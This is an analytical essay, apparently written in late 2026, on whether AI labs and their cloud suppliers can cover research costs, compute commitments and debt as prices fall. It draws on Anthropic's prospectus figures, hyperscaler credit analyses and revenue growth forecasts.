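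A lab can recover its research spending from a temporary lead only if it earns enough profit before competitors catch up. If a lab spends $40 billion a year on research and leads for half of each year, it must earn the whole $40 billion, after running costs, in those six months.

Goldstein and Salib also sketch a future in which profits stay small. In their scenario for 2045, the four leading AI companies each take in $10 trillion a year, but competition holds their margins to about 1%, or $100 billion each. Investors earn poor returns while society gains enormously. They don't suggest that the labs would become insolvent or that their lenders would lose money. But they describe prices that cover little more than the energy and compute for running the models, so it is unclear how the companies would pay for research. If the $100 billion is profit before research costs, any lab that spent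 more than that on research would lose money.

### When price competition leaves nothing for fixed costs

The three-lab market in the previous section shows how quickly this could become a problem. The labs share $360 billion of revenue, each has fixed costs of $40 billion, and all three break even when they charge 1.5 times their running costs. If total revenue stays the same as prices fall, because customers use more, the results are:

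| Price as a multiple of running cost | Revenue per lab | Running costs per lab | Profit per lab after fixed costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | $120 billion | $80 billion | $0 |
| 1.25 | $120 billion | $96 billion | −$16 billion |
| 1.0 | $120 billion | $120 billion | −$40 billion |

A price cut of one-sixth costs each lab $16 billion a year. When the price reaches the cost of inference, each lab loses its full $40 billion, and the three together lose $120 billion. At that price, revenue still hasn't fallen, and usage is 50% higher than at the start. Data-center owners would see more demand than ever from tenants that could pay the rent only with investors' money, so full data centers are poor evidence that the tenants are solvent.

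The economist Dean Baker argues in *The Economics Behind the Collapse of the AI Bubble* (2026) that cheap open-weight models will prevent OpenAI and Anthropic from earning enough to meet their compute leases. In *On the Money* (2026), he estimates that they need at least $1 trillion a year to break even. Both companies also sell cheap models, but at 50 cents per million output tokens, they would have to sell 10¹⁸ tokens to bring in even $500 billion.

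Baker finds that quantity implausible. It is about 120 times OpenRouter's traffic in October 2026, counting both input and output. But OpenRouter's traffic had grown more than ten-thousandfold since February 2024, which makes usage on that scale harder to rule out. Baker also overstates the case in saying that almost nobody has any use for frontier models. The investor Tunguz (2026) reports in *A Change in AI Strategy* that their share of tokens had fallen from 53% in August to the mid-40s, which is still large.

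Tunguz's other figures support Baker's case more strongly. OpenAI cut the price of its cheap Luna model by over 80% to win customers, and across the market prices fell 41% while usage rose 50%. If the market-wide figures cover the same customers and period, total spending fell by about 12%. The table above is based on steady spending, so the labs would be worse off than it shows.

Others reach similar conclusions for different reasons. In June 2026, the trading firm Citadel Securities compared AI with airlines, describing it as an indispensable service whose capital costs and price competition could keep profits low. Torsten Slok is the chief economist at Apollo, whose funds are lending against Anthropic's chips. He warned that the most profitable companies in the AI supply chain depend on the least profitable ones continuing to raise revenue or capital, Fortune (2026) reported.

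A lab in this position could try to save itself by cutting research and relying on income from its existing model. Garicano and Saa-Requejo think that labs "cannot stop and harvest", because competitors would catch up. Their example is EMI, which invented the CT scanner in the early 1970s, put all the revenue back into staying ahead and needed rescuing by 1980. They conclude that labs may make little profit even when sales are high.

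Zhang and colleagues found that a frontier model's share of revenue on OpenRouter halves within twelve weeks, mostly because rivals release newer models. Developers seldom cut the price of a model already on sale, so this isn't an ordinary price war, but the competition still forces labs to keep paying for new models.

Evidence from early 2026 also suggested that AI wasn't yet a commodity. *State of AI* (2026), a study of OpenRouter usage, found that demand responded only weakly to price and that many users would pay extra for quality and reliability. Luna's price cut came later, but one company's discount on a cheap model doesn't show that customers have stopped paying more for the best models.

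Scarce compute also holds off a full price war. The asset manager Vontobel's *Open vs. closed models* argues that when chips and electricity are short, their scarcity sets the price of inference, however cheap the model is. Companies selling undifferentiated models may suffer while those that own the capacity do well. If supply catches up with demand, cloud companies that can all host the same open models will undercut one another, and revenue per chip may no longer cover depreciation. A data-center owner whose tenant fails can probably find another during a shortage but may not during a glut, and the newer companies are the owners most likely to be in debt.

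Investors seem to have treated Kimi K3 as a threat mainly to companies that sell little besides models. Taboga reports that shares in the Chinese labs Zhipu and MiniMax fell 35% and 17% between 15 and 17 July 2026, while Alibaba, which develops models but has many other businesses, lost less than 1%. Taboga warns against attributing these falls to the release alone, since earnings reports, a wider fall in chip stocks and renewed fighting between the US and Iran came at the same time.

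### When losses bring concentration back

One objection is that labs can't lose $40 billion a year forever, so some will leave and the survivors will be able to raise prices. If one of the three labs in the previous section's model dropped out and the other two stopped undercutting each other, each would have $90 billion left after running costs, or $50 billion after fixed costs as well. A survivor that had lost $40 billion a year for three years could recover its losses in about two and a half years. Investors who expect this have a reason to keep funding the losses, and that funding prolongs the price war and makes the eventual failures larger.

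The reply holds if newcomers can't enter the market once prices rise. Goldstein and Salib's argument implies that they could enter by cheaply matching what the leading models could do a year or two earlier. The surviving companies could then charge high prices only for what their newest models do better, although those improvements might bring in most of the revenue.

Open-weight models also make exit less effective, because a published model remains available after its developer goes bankrupt. The model becomes outdated, however, so much depends on who pays for its successor. Zhang and colleagues show that open models would keep taking customers even if every commercial lab stopped improving, but they assume that open models would continue to advance at the frontier's former pace. That is doubtful if open-weight developers learn largely by copying the leading labs, since they would have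 less to copy once those labs stopped improving.

Some developers of open models can pay for them with revenue from other businesses. Nvidia publishes models and sells the chips that run them, and Alibaba has a cloud business. Chinese labs can also draw on state-backed investment funds and subsidized computing. As long as backers like these keep paying for open models near the frontier, bankruptcies among the labs won't restore much of the survivors' power over prices.

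Labs might also gain market power without any bankruptcies. In *Up the Stack*, Kapur expects them to avoid becoming commodity suppliers by selling more of the software that customers use around the model, which would reduce competition and increase customer lock-in. A company may need months to replace its accounting system, for example, even if it can switch models in an afternoon.

Even if losses restore concentration, the labs most likely to leave the market are those without another source of income, such as OpenAI and Anthropic. These labs also owe suppliers years of payments. If one of them failed, higher prices would help the surviving labs pay their suppliers, but the failed lab's creditors would still be trying to recover their money.

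## The view that revenue growth will cover the spending

Companies can survive price cuts and expensive research more easily in a market that triples every year. Optimists accept that the labs and their suppliers have taken on enormous bills, but expect revenue to outgrow them. They also think these companies could absorb a mistake if growth were slower than planned.

### Revenue has beaten most forecasts

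Benjamin Todd (2026) scored 18 months of AI forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting world events, had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, but Todd counts $100 billion by July. *AI 2027*, a scenario of unusually fast progress, put the largest AI company's annual revenue at $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was around $65 billion.

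The growth has also lasted for several years. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that the two labs' combined revenue tripled in 2024, more than quadrupled in 2025 and had grown another 3.5-fold by August 2026, to $105 billion a year. Technology companies with more than $1 billion in revenue very rarely double it in a year.

Revenue is the one area where Todd may have been too optimistic. His median forecast for frontier AI revenue was $225 billion by the end of 2026. To reach that, the two labs' revenue would have to roughly double again between August and December.

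Todd also found that AI company leaders scored well as forecasters, because what they predicted for the next six months tended to happen within six to 18 months. That record is less reassuring for lenders, since a borrower whose revenue arrives a year late still has to make payments in the meantime. Amodei thought a delay of that length could destroy a lab.

Todd also compared revenue with forecasts, not costs. The labs raised their spending plans as their revenue rose, so revenue that beats a 2025 forecast may still be too small to cover their 2026 commitments.

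### What annualized revenue measures

Annualized revenue is sales from a short recent period projected over a year. OpenAI uses a four-week period, according to reporting that Parekh quotes in *AI: Diving into OpenAI vs Anthropic financial growth metrics*. A year has 13 such periods, so $4 billion of sales in four weeks becomes $52 billion of annualized revenue.

For a fast-growing company, annualized revenue is much higher than the revenue it received over the past year. Suppose sales are $1 billion in January and grow 10% a month. By December they are $2.85 billion a month, or $34 billion annualized, but the company has taken in $21 billion during the year.

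The gaps at the labs are larger. Anthropic's actual revenue for 2025 was about $4.6 billion, while its annualized figure had passed $9 billion. OpenAI expects about $35 billion of actual revenue in 2026, half the annualized rate it hopes to reach by December. These figures come from Bloomberg's reporting, which 董 summarizes in *万亿估值背后的“数字口径游戏”*. Rapid growth normally produces such gaps, but a lab has to pay this year's bills out of its actual revenue.

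The two labs' revenue figures are also hard to compare or add together, because only Anthropic counts the full value of sales through cloud partners. In September 2026, news outlets reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue was $70 billion, a figure that attempted to restate its sales using Anthropic's method. By OpenAI's own accounting, it was $50 billion, as Mills (2026) explained in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*. OpenAI hadn't lost any customers, but AI stocks fell on news of the lower figure, according to Wheatley (2026) in *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower*.

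Annualized revenue, used carefully, can reveal a slowdown that quarterly totals obscure. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that Anthropic's revenue rose 144% in the second quarter of 2026 and 47% in the third, to $17 billion. Growth of 47% a quarter would still more than quadruple revenue in a year. But Blodget (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth just flattened (really)*, argued from a slightly lower early figure that sales had barely grown between July and September.

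The final figure mostly supports Blodget. Anthropic's annualized revenue had reportedly reached $65 billion by the end of July, or about $5.4 billion a month. Three months at that rate would bring in $16.3 billion, close to the actual $17 billion. If July's sales matched the reported rate, revenue grew about 4–5% a month in August and September, or about 70% a year. Tripling in a year requires growth of nearly 10% a month. Two summer months are weak evidence of a lasting slowdown, and price cuts and discounts reduced the quarter's revenue by about $600 million. But people who predict a price war would expect those price cuts.

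### The case for lending to the hyperscalers

Matt Brill, who runs North American investment-grade credit at the asset manager Invesco, makes the optimists' case for the hyperscalers, the companies doing most of the building. *Who pays for the AI revolution?* (Brill, 2026) reports that their debt had grown by $365 billion since the end of 2024, while their annual EBITDA (earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortization) had grown by $323 billion. Companies earn EBITDA every year, so the extra debt equals little more than one year of the extra earnings.

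Brill invests in such bonds, and Invesco's portfolios may hold debt from the companies he discusses. But he is holding some money back because he expects the bonds to get cheaper as more companies compete for capital.

EBITDA excludes depreciation and interest, so it makes companies whose equipment wears out quickly look more profitable than they are. Suppose a cloud company borrows $100 billion at 5% to buy chips that last four years, and renting them out brings in $30 billion a year after running costs. Its EBITDA rises by $30 billion a year, which looks healthy relative to the new debt. But over four years it collects $120 billion, spends $100 billion on chips and pays $20 billion in interest, leaving no profit.

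Free cash flow, which is cash from operations minus capital expenditure, is a stricter test because it counts the chips when the company buys them. Brill expects the hyperscalers' combined free cash flow to fall to a low of about −$200 billion in 2027 and turn positive again by 2029. Until then, the companies will need to keep borrowing, draw down their cash or sell shares.

The recovery depends on Brill's other forecast, that EBITDA will grow 30% a year from 2026 to 2029, reaching 2.2 times its 2026 level. Apollo's *Hyperscaler Credit Rests on One Consensus Assumption* describes a steeper path, in which operating cash flow rises from $600 billion to $2 trillion. Analysts raised their forecasts for operating cash flow in July 2026, but they raised those for capital expenditure by more, so the free cash flow they expected fell, according to Apollo's *consensus just revised up capex for hyperscalers*.

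### Strong parent companies

Optimists' first response to the risk that these forecasts are wrong is that the companies that would take the loss are financially strong. Microsoft's debt is about 0.6 times its yearly EBITDA, Alphabet's 0.4 times and Amazon's 1.2 times, according to an Invesco analysis published in October 2026 in Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Invesco: AI e debito*. Invesco estimated that the five largest hyperscalers had $273 billion left after paying for their 2026 investments and dividends. If Brill's forecast is for the same five companies, that would be enough to cover the 2027 shortfall, but not two shortfalls of that size.

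This protection would mostly survive a general fall in demand for AI, because Alphabet would still earn money from advertising and Amazon from retail. But some of the expected growth in EBITDA would disappear, because that growth includes the labs' payments for compute.

Credit ratings are weaker evidence of financial strength than they seem. According to Nangle's *Are credit rating agencies getting fed up with hyperscalers?* (2026), S&P says the six biggest hyperscalers don't quantify their returns on AI investment, so it has to assume that the investments will work out. A high rating therefore partly depends on the assumption that the optimists are trying to prove. S&P executive Mark Habib also warned in October that hyperscalers might have more AI-related debt exposure than public information shows, according to EconoTimes' *S&P Executive Says Hyperscalers May Carry More AI Debt Than Is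 Visible* (2026).

Many of the companies most exposed to a fall in demand don't have a strong parent company. Blodget notes that neoclouds such as CoreWeave have borrowed tens of billions of dollars on the assumption that demand for compute will grow extremely quickly for years. OpenAI and Anthropic have no parent company either. Even a hyperscaler may have raised money through a special-purpose vehicle whose debts it hasn't fully guaranteed. The lenders can then claim from the hyperscaler only what it promised, however much cash it has.

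### Renting the chips to someone else

Lenders can also fall back on the chips and buildings. If a lab stops paying and compute is scarce, the owner can rent the capacity to another customer.

Compute was scarce in the early autumn of 2026. Older chips normally get cheaper as better ones arrive, but 정 (2026) reported in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* that the rental price of Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, rose 22% in a month to $3.28 an hour because companies couldn't get newer chips and were renting H100s instead. The neocloud Nebius raised its hourly prices for four Nvidia chips by 17–21% from 1 October, according to Scott (2026) in *Nebius (NASDAQ: NBIS) Hikes AI Compute Prices By Up To 21%*. In such a market, an owner that lost a tenant might find another at a higher rent.

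But rental prices move quickly and are difficult to measure. The H100 price had ranged from about $2.50 to over $3 within those 30 days. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported that in mid-October one index of actual transactions was at $2.74, while the median advertised price was $3.53. By late November, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described "a sudden overhang of supply". The shortage may return, but if a tenant fails during a five-year loan, the lender needs a replacement then, even if there is a surplus.

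The argument works much better when one customer fails than when all of them cut back. Suppose data centers can supply 100 units of compute and customers want 110 at the current price. If a customer that uses 10 units goes bankrupt, the others still want 100, and every chip stays in use. If all the customers instead cut back by 20%, they want only 88 units, and 12 sit idle.

Owners of idle chips then have a reason to accept very low rents. Once a data center is built, any rent that covers its running costs is better than none, and those are only about a tenth of its full annual cost. Cheaper compute would attract new users, which should stop rents from falling as low as running costs, but an owner with large debts could default long before rents reached that level.

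Whether an owner can re-let its chips depends on why it lost the tenant. If a rival has taken a failed lab's customers, it may want the lab's site too. A price war is more dangerous for the owner, because several large tenants may cut back at once if investors stop covering the labs' losses. The five leading labs were probably using between two-fifths and half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so there may not be enough other customers to replace them.

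### Slowing down in time

The companies could also spend less. A hyperscaler can postpone data centers it hasn't started, and its lenders may force it to. As borrowing gets more expensive, new data centers stop earning enough to justify their cost, and Apollo suggests the building boom could slow itself down this way.

Hyperscalers could improve their finances quickly by cutting investment. A 30% cut to the roughly $700 billion they planned to invest in 2026 would save $210 billion, about as much as the shortfall Brill expects in 2027. But if they all cut back at once, chipmakers and construction companies would lose the same $210 billion in orders.

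The labs are less able to slow their spending. Anthropic has committed to spend about $895 billion, mostly on compute and infrastructure, according to Nolan. That is about 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter rate. The payments are spread over many years, but Anthropic has given up much of its freedom to cut them in return for cheaper compute.

Rivalry also discourages companies from being the first to slow their spending. Labs can't easily cut research while others continue, and a cloud company without spare capacity may lose customers to one that has it. Companies are therefore most likely to slow down together, which harms their suppliers more than if they slowed down at different times.

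### How much growth, and for how long

Brill's version of the optimistic view requires three years of 30% EBITDA growth at the hyperscalers and lenders who are willing to keep lending until 2029. The labs' revenue has to grow much faster. Baker's break-even estimate of at least $1 trillion a year is nearly ten times what OpenAI and Anthropic were earning in August 2026.

You and Bye sketch how growth might normally slow as an industry matures, from tripling each year to doubling, then to 50%, and then to 20–30%. The table applies that pattern to the $105 billion, using 25% for the last stage. In one case the labs triple their revenue once more before growth slows, and in the other the slowdown has already begun.

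| August of | Combined revenue with one more tripling | Combined revenue if the slowdown has begun |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | $315 billion | $210 billion |
| 2028 | $630 billion | $315 billion |
| 2029 | $945 billion | $394 billion |
| 2030 | $1,181 billion | $492 billion |

One more year of tripling revenue would take the labs past $1 trillion in late 2029, about when Brill expects the hyperscalers' free cash flow to recover. Otherwise, they would get there in late 2033. That four-year delay is most of the term of Anthropic's five-year chip leases.

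You and Bye don't know which path is more likely. Revenue took off around the time Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025, when coding agents became good enough for many companies to use. This could have been a one-time jump, like the one after ChatGPT's release, when OpenAI's revenue grew more than tenfold in 2023 and then threefold in 2024. Or each improvement in the models could make them useful for another kind of work and start a new wave of adoption. Even then, revenue couldn't keep tripling every year for long, because six more years of that would make the labs' revenue as large as today's world economy.

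You and Bye also think that if combined revenue passes $300 billion in the next year, AI will eventually become a trillion-dollar industry even if the models stop improving. Even if they are right, lenders could lose money, because the loans may come due before the industry reaches that size. Slok (2026), in *A Slower AI Payoff Would Be Everyone's Problem*, raises the same concern about the hyperscalers, whose expected recovery could take longer if prices keep falling and Chinese models keep gaining customers.

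## Do a lab's revenues outgrow its compute bill?

Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October 2026 and listed its shares on 19 November, giving outsiders their first detailed accounts of a leading independent lab. Its revenue grew much faster than its spending on compute over the year to September, but more slowly than that spending between the second and third quarters.

### Two dollars of revenue for every dollar of compute

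Kahn reports that Anthropic claims to make more than two dollars of revenue for every dollar it spends on computing infrastructure. But its revenue in the first half of 2026, $16.28 billion, was only 1.8 times its own total for compute and infrastructure, $8.945 billion. Revenue was 6.8 times the $2.4 billion cost of serving customers, but only 1.3 times the sum of that cost and the $9.7 billion Kahn gives for research.

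The claim describes only the second quarter. According to Tully, Anthropic calls the measure "compute efficiency", and in that quarter it was $11.6 billion of revenue divided by $5.6 billion of compute costs, or 2.08. The research firm Sacra's company profile, *Anthropic*, notes that the compute figure covers more than answering customers' requests, so the ratio isn't a gross margin. It is stricter than a gross margin in that it includes research compute, but it leaves out salaries, marketing and whatever Anthropic pays cloud companies for selling its models.

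The table below combines figures from Tully, Sacra, Parekh and Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026). Some quarterly compute figures are differences between reported totals, so they are approximate. The last column divides the increase in compute by the increase in revenue since the row above.

| Quarter | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Revenue per dollar of compute | Extra compute per extra dollar of revenue |
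|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | $0.38 billion | $0.94 billion | $0.40 | – |
| Q4 2025 | $2.04 billion | $2.96 billion | $0.69 | $1.21 |
| Q1 2026 | $4.73 billion | $3.39 billion | $1.40 | $0.16 |
| Q2 2026 | $11.56 billion | $5.56 billion | $2.08 | $0.32 |
| Q3 2026 | $16.96 billion | $9.86 billion | $1.72 | $0.80 |

In early 2026, Anthropic was adding revenue with very little extra spending on compute. By the third quarter, 80 cents of each additional dollar of revenue went to additional compute. Revenue rose 47% from the previous quarter, while compute spending rose 78%. Compared with a year earlier, revenue had still grown about twelvefold and compute spending about fivefold, but nearly all of the improvement in revenue relative to compute had happened by June.

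Anthropic blames the lower margin mainly on $5 billion of compute that it rented under short-term commitments, at higher prices. If the short-term price was 50% above the multi-year price, the same compute would have cost $3.3 billion under longer contracts, and the quarter's ratio would have been 2.07, almost exactly the same as in the second quarter. A premium of that size could therefore explain the whole decline, provided Anthropic rented little short-term compute before July. Price cuts, which reduced revenue by $600 million, mattered much less. Without that reduction, the ratio would have been 1.78.

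If the premium explains the fall in the ratio, the ratio should recover as cheaper long-term capacity becomes available. If the premium was much smaller than 50%, Anthropic was also using more compute per dollar of sales, either because research was expanding or because customers were getting more for their money.

The ratio in the October prospectus was nearly four months old, and an amendment a week later showed it had fallen. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, rejects the suggestion that Anthropic was hiding a bad quarter, because 26 days is very little time to prepare full accounts. Anthropic had also already shown investors its preliminary revenue.

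### Why an $80.7 billion loss used so little cash

Anthropic's net loss for the first half of 2026 was $80.7 billion, five times its revenue. Its operating loss, the amount by which the costs of running the business exceeded revenue, was only $693 million.

Most of the difference comes from convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. Suppose an investor lends a company $1 billion and can exchange the note for shares that are currently worth $1 billion. If the value of those shares rises to $2.5 billion, so does the value of the note. A company that records its notes at their current value then has to raise the debt on its books from $1 billion to $2.5 billion and report the $1.5 billion increase as a loss, even though it hasn't paid out any money.

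Investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion in February 2026 and $965 billion in May, so its notes became much more valuable. Revaluing the notes and similar instruments accounted for $72.4 billion of the loss, according to Parekh, and a related adjustment to Anthropic's agreements to sell notes accounted for another $8.8 billion. Without those two items, Anthropic would have made a profit of roughly $0.5 billion, presumably from interest on its cash. Revaluation also accounted for $21.9 billion of the third quarter's $23.3 billion net loss.

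The revaluation does reflect a cost to existing shareholders, who would have given up less of the company if it had raised the same money later at a higher share price. But it doesn't make Anthropic less able to pay its suppliers, and the debt disappears when the notes convert. The accounting can also mislead in the other direction. If Anthropic's value fell while the notes were outstanding, it would report a gain, probably in the same year that it was losing customers.

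Operating results are more useful but also need some adjustment. Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter, its only profitable quarter of the past seven, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026). It made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, but would have made a profit of about $1.4 billion without $2 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations. Anthropic also excludes share-based pay from its own adjusted figures, which show an operating margin of 19% in the second quarter and 15% in the third.

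Anthropic's operations also generated $6.6 billion in cash in the first nine months of 2026, after consuming $2 billion in the same months of 2025. Tully calculates that free cash flow was about $3.45 billion in the first half of 2026, but that figure makes Anthropic's finances look stronger than they are, because the company had barely started to pay for the capacity it had ordered. At the end of June, it had signed $321.4 billion of leases that hadn't begun.

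At the end of September, Anthropic had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments and could borrow another $14.8 billion from its banks. Mowshowitz points out that it had spent very little of the roughly $141 billion it had raised.

The November listing then raised $81.3 billion at $83 a share, the most any company has raised by going public, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Two days earlier, Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) showed that existing shareholders planned to sell just under 3% of the shares on offer. If that proportion held, Anthropic received about $79 billion before fees, which would bring its cash to around $211 billion.

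### How much Anthropic has promised to pay

Reporters who read Anthropic's October prospectus estimated its total commitments at between $475 billion and about $800 billion. Anthropic left the total blank, and Global Data Center Hub points out that the amounts listed overlap, so adding them up counts some commitments twice.

Kahn's $475 billion covers purchases of cloud computing from Amazon, Alphabet, SpaceXAI, Microsoft and two smaller providers, Nscale and Lambda. Chip leases bring the total to as much as $750 billion. Tully added up seven contracts for services and equipment and got $630 billion. Parekh and Mowshowitz both got roughly $800 billion. Parekh's breakdown by partner includes about $161 billion for Google's TPU chips, which Anthropic leases through Broadcom, and about $115 billion for Google's cloud.

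*Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports a range of $542–567 billion, which is harder to interpret. It consists of $417 billion of signed deals and an estimated $125–150 billion for capacity between 2028 and 2031. Anthropic doesn't include that estimate in its table of commitments. Forlini also dates the $417 billion to the end of 2025, but Global Data Center Hub's reading is that Anthropic then had only $54.6 billion of purchase commitments and $50.2 billion of leases that hadn't started.

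In November, Anthropic disclosed the total for its compute commitments, which it had previously left blank. The total was $895.4 billion in its first amended filing and $900.9 billion eight days later, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).

| Reported total | What it counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| $475 billion | Cloud computing purchases | Chip leases |
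| $542–567 billion | Signed compute deals and an estimate for 2028–31 | Apparently many of the leases |
| $630 billion | Seven service and equipment contracts | Other contracts |
| $750–800 billion | Cloud purchases and chip leases | Later deals and some other obligations |
| $900.9 billion | Purchase and lease commitments in the November 10 amendment | Estimated payments of $150–175 billion |

The last figure is the best, because Anthropic could remove the overlaps and include deals it signed after the summer. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) gives the $150–175 billion not included in that figure. If Anthropic makes those payments too, the total will be more than $1 trillion.

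Only $70.7 billion of the $900.9 billion is due in the 12 months after September 2026. Another $381 billion is due from October 2027 to the end of 2030, an average of $117 billion a year. The remaining $449 billion, about half the total, is due from 2031 to 2045.

The longest commitments are for power and buildings. Some of these contracts last 20 years, with payments that rise annually and no limit on the fuel costs the supplier can pass on. Anthropic's chip leases last only five years, so it will still be paying for some power plants several generations of chips from now. Its strategy is to secure buildings early "while deferring larger accelerator investments", which lets it choose the chips later.

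About 70% of Tully's total, or $441 billion, is non-cancellable. Anthropic's deals with SpaceXAI, worth up to $120.5 billion through 2029, probably make up much of the rest, because their cancellation terms are looser.

Anthropic's commitments have grown about as fast as its revenue. At the end of 2025 they came to roughly $105 billion, or 12 times its annualized revenue of $9 billion. Sacra estimates that annualized revenue had grown almost ninefold, to $80 billion, by the end of October 2026, but by November the commitments were still about 11 times that figure.

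### Customers who can leave at short notice

Anthropic's customers have promised it far less, and many can leave at short notice. Usage-based charges made up 79% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and subscriptions the rest.

At the end of September, customers had contracted to buy $13.8 billion of services that Anthropic hadn't yet delivered. Even if Anthropic delivers them all within a year, the revenue will cover less than a fifth of the $70.7 billion due in the same period. Anthropic has been trying to narrow the gap by offering cheaper tokens to companies that sign multi-year deals with minimum spending. Contracted revenue rose 28% in the third quarter, but total revenue rose 47%, so a growing share of sales came without such a commitment.

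Anthropic's customers are free to leave, but so far they have stayed. Its net revenue retention was about 900%, meaning that customers from a year earlier were now spending roughly nine times as much. No customer accounted for more than a tenth of revenue in the first nine months, and the top five together made up about a quarter, so losing any one of them would hurt the company but wouldn't endanger it.

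A general cutback in customer spending would be much more serious. Customers who can raise their spending ninefold in a year without signing anything can also cut it quickly, and a recession or a cheaper rival could lead thousands of them to do so at the same time. Anthropic warned investors that it could not assure them its revenue would "continue to grow at all", according to MarketWatch.

A hypothetical example shows how fixed commitments magnify the effect of a revenue shortfall. A lab has $50 billion of revenue and expects it to double next year, so it signs contracts for $80 billion of compute. For simplicity, it has no other costs.

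| Revenue growth | Revenue | Left after a fixed bill of $80 billion | Left if compute cost 80 cents per dollar of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $100 billion | $20 billion | $20 billion |
| 60% | $80 billion | $0 | $16 billion |
| 50% | $75 billion | −$5 billion | $15 billion |
| 0% | $50 billion | −$30 billion | $10 billion |

Even with 50% growth, the lab is $5 billion short. Revenue 25% below plan puts its profit 125% below plan. If the lab could buy compute only as customers needed it, the same growth would leave it with $15 billion.

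Real labs fall somewhere between the last two columns. They can move spare capacity from customers to research, which has some value but brings in no cash that year, or they may be able to sublet it. They can also borrow or raise money from investors to cover a shortfall, if investors believe it's temporary.

### Buying compute before the demand exists

Anthropic typically has to arrange compute 12 to 18 months in advance. Amodei warned in February 2026 that being off by a year could destroy a lab. A delay does more damage when both revenue and commitments are growing quickly.

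Suppose the lab in the example expects revenue to double twice, from $50 billion to $100 billion and then $200 billion, and commits to compute bills of $80 billion and then $160 billion. If revenue grows on schedule, the lab makes $20 billion in the first year and $40 billion in the second. If the growth starts a year late, revenue is $50 billion in the first year and $100 billion in the second, leaving the lab short by $30 billion and then $60 billion. It has to find $90 billion to cover those two years, even though it correctly forecast the level revenue would eventually reach.

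A lab that buys too little compute could also lose customers to competitors, Amodei said at a conference in December 2025, according to EconoTimes. He said Anthropic plans around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of what it considers possible, so that it can still pay its bills if demand is lower than expected.

A standard model of ordering stock before demand is known shows how cautious that is. Let *u* be the cost of having one unit too few and *o* the cost of having one too many. The buyer should keep ordering until the probability that demand falls short of the order reaches

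*u* / (*u* + *o*)

Suppose a unit of compute costs $1 under a long contract and $1.50 at short notice. Each unit the lab is short costs an extra 50 cents, and each unused unit wastes $1. The formula gives 0.5/1.5, so the lab should buy enough to meet the 33rd percentile of demand. Planning for the 10th percentile makes sense only if an unused unit is nine times as costly as a missing one. That may be reasonable for a lab that could go bankrupt, because the harm from overbuying goes well beyond the wasted money.

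Anthropic has admitted to underestimating its compute needs in the past. Such caution cost it about $1.7 billion in the third quarter, when it spent $5 billion renting compute at short notice, at a 50% premium. The overpayment was about a tenth of its $17 billion quarterly revenue, which is annoying but not dangerous.

Anthropic may no longer be so cautious. Amodei described the policy when the company had about $105 billion of commitments, and it has since added nearly $800 billion. Revenue also far exceeded what a pessimistic forecast would have suggested, so a 10th-percentile scenario in late 2026 might justify much larger purchases than one in late 2025.

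Published figures allow a rough test. Anthropic has commitments of $451.6 billion through the end of 2030. Its third-quarter adjusted margin implies that costs other than compute, excluding share-based pay and donations, were about $4.6 billion a quarter. If those costs stay the same, they will add $77 billion over the 17 quarters to the end of 2030, bringing the total to about $529 billion. Paying that from revenue alone would take an average of $124 billion a year. If Anthropic also spent all of its $211 billion of cash, it would need only $75 billion of revenue a year, slightly less than Sacra's estimate of Anthropic's annualized revenue in October.

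Anthropic could apparently stop growing and still pay its bills until 2031. But if its revenue fell to $60 billion a year, a quarter below October's rate, it would run out of cash before the end of 2030, with a total shortfall of about $63 billion.

This test favours Anthropic because it assumes that the company buys no more compute, gives no pay rises and never has to make the additional $150–175 billion of estimated payments. A lab with no growth for four years would also find it hard to raise money for the $449 billion due later. But the result suggests that the headline total exaggerates the immediate danger. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the data company PitchBook, had worried about spending of more than $600 billion before 2031, and the committed amount is well below that.

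Staying solvent is also much easier than earning a good return. If all $70.7 billion due in the year to September 2027 counts as compute expense, Anthropic will need about $122 billion of revenue that year to keep its third-quarter ratio of revenue to compute expense, 1.72. That is 80% more than its annualized third-quarter revenue. Returning to a ratio of 2.08 would take $147 billion.

Sacra's estimates suggest that the first of these targets is within reach. Annualized revenue rose from $65 billion in July to $80 billion at the end of October, or about 7% a month. If that pace continued, revenue for the year to September 2027 would be around $120 billion.

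### OpenAI's bill is larger than its revenue

OpenAI hasn't published comparable accounts, and its own listing has reportedly slipped to 2027, according to *Anthropic 3Q26 Profit Over $1B* (Brookhart, Huang and Patel, 2026). The available figures come mostly from the press and statements to investors. OpenAI's expected 2026 revenue of about $35 billion is about 70 cents for each dollar of the $50 billion it plans to spend on compute. Anthropic's ratio was roughly the same at the end of 2025, but in the first nine months of 2026 it took in $1.77 per dollar of compute.

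On these numbers, OpenAI will spend $15 billion more on compute alone in 2026 than it earns in revenue. It therefore depends on investors to pay this year's suppliers, while Anthropic depends on future customers to pay for computing capacity, most of which hasn't opened yet. OpenAI's position could improve quickly, as Anthropic's did. Anthropic's revenue per dollar of compute rose from 69 cents to $2.08 in two quarters, after its coding tools became popular with businesses.

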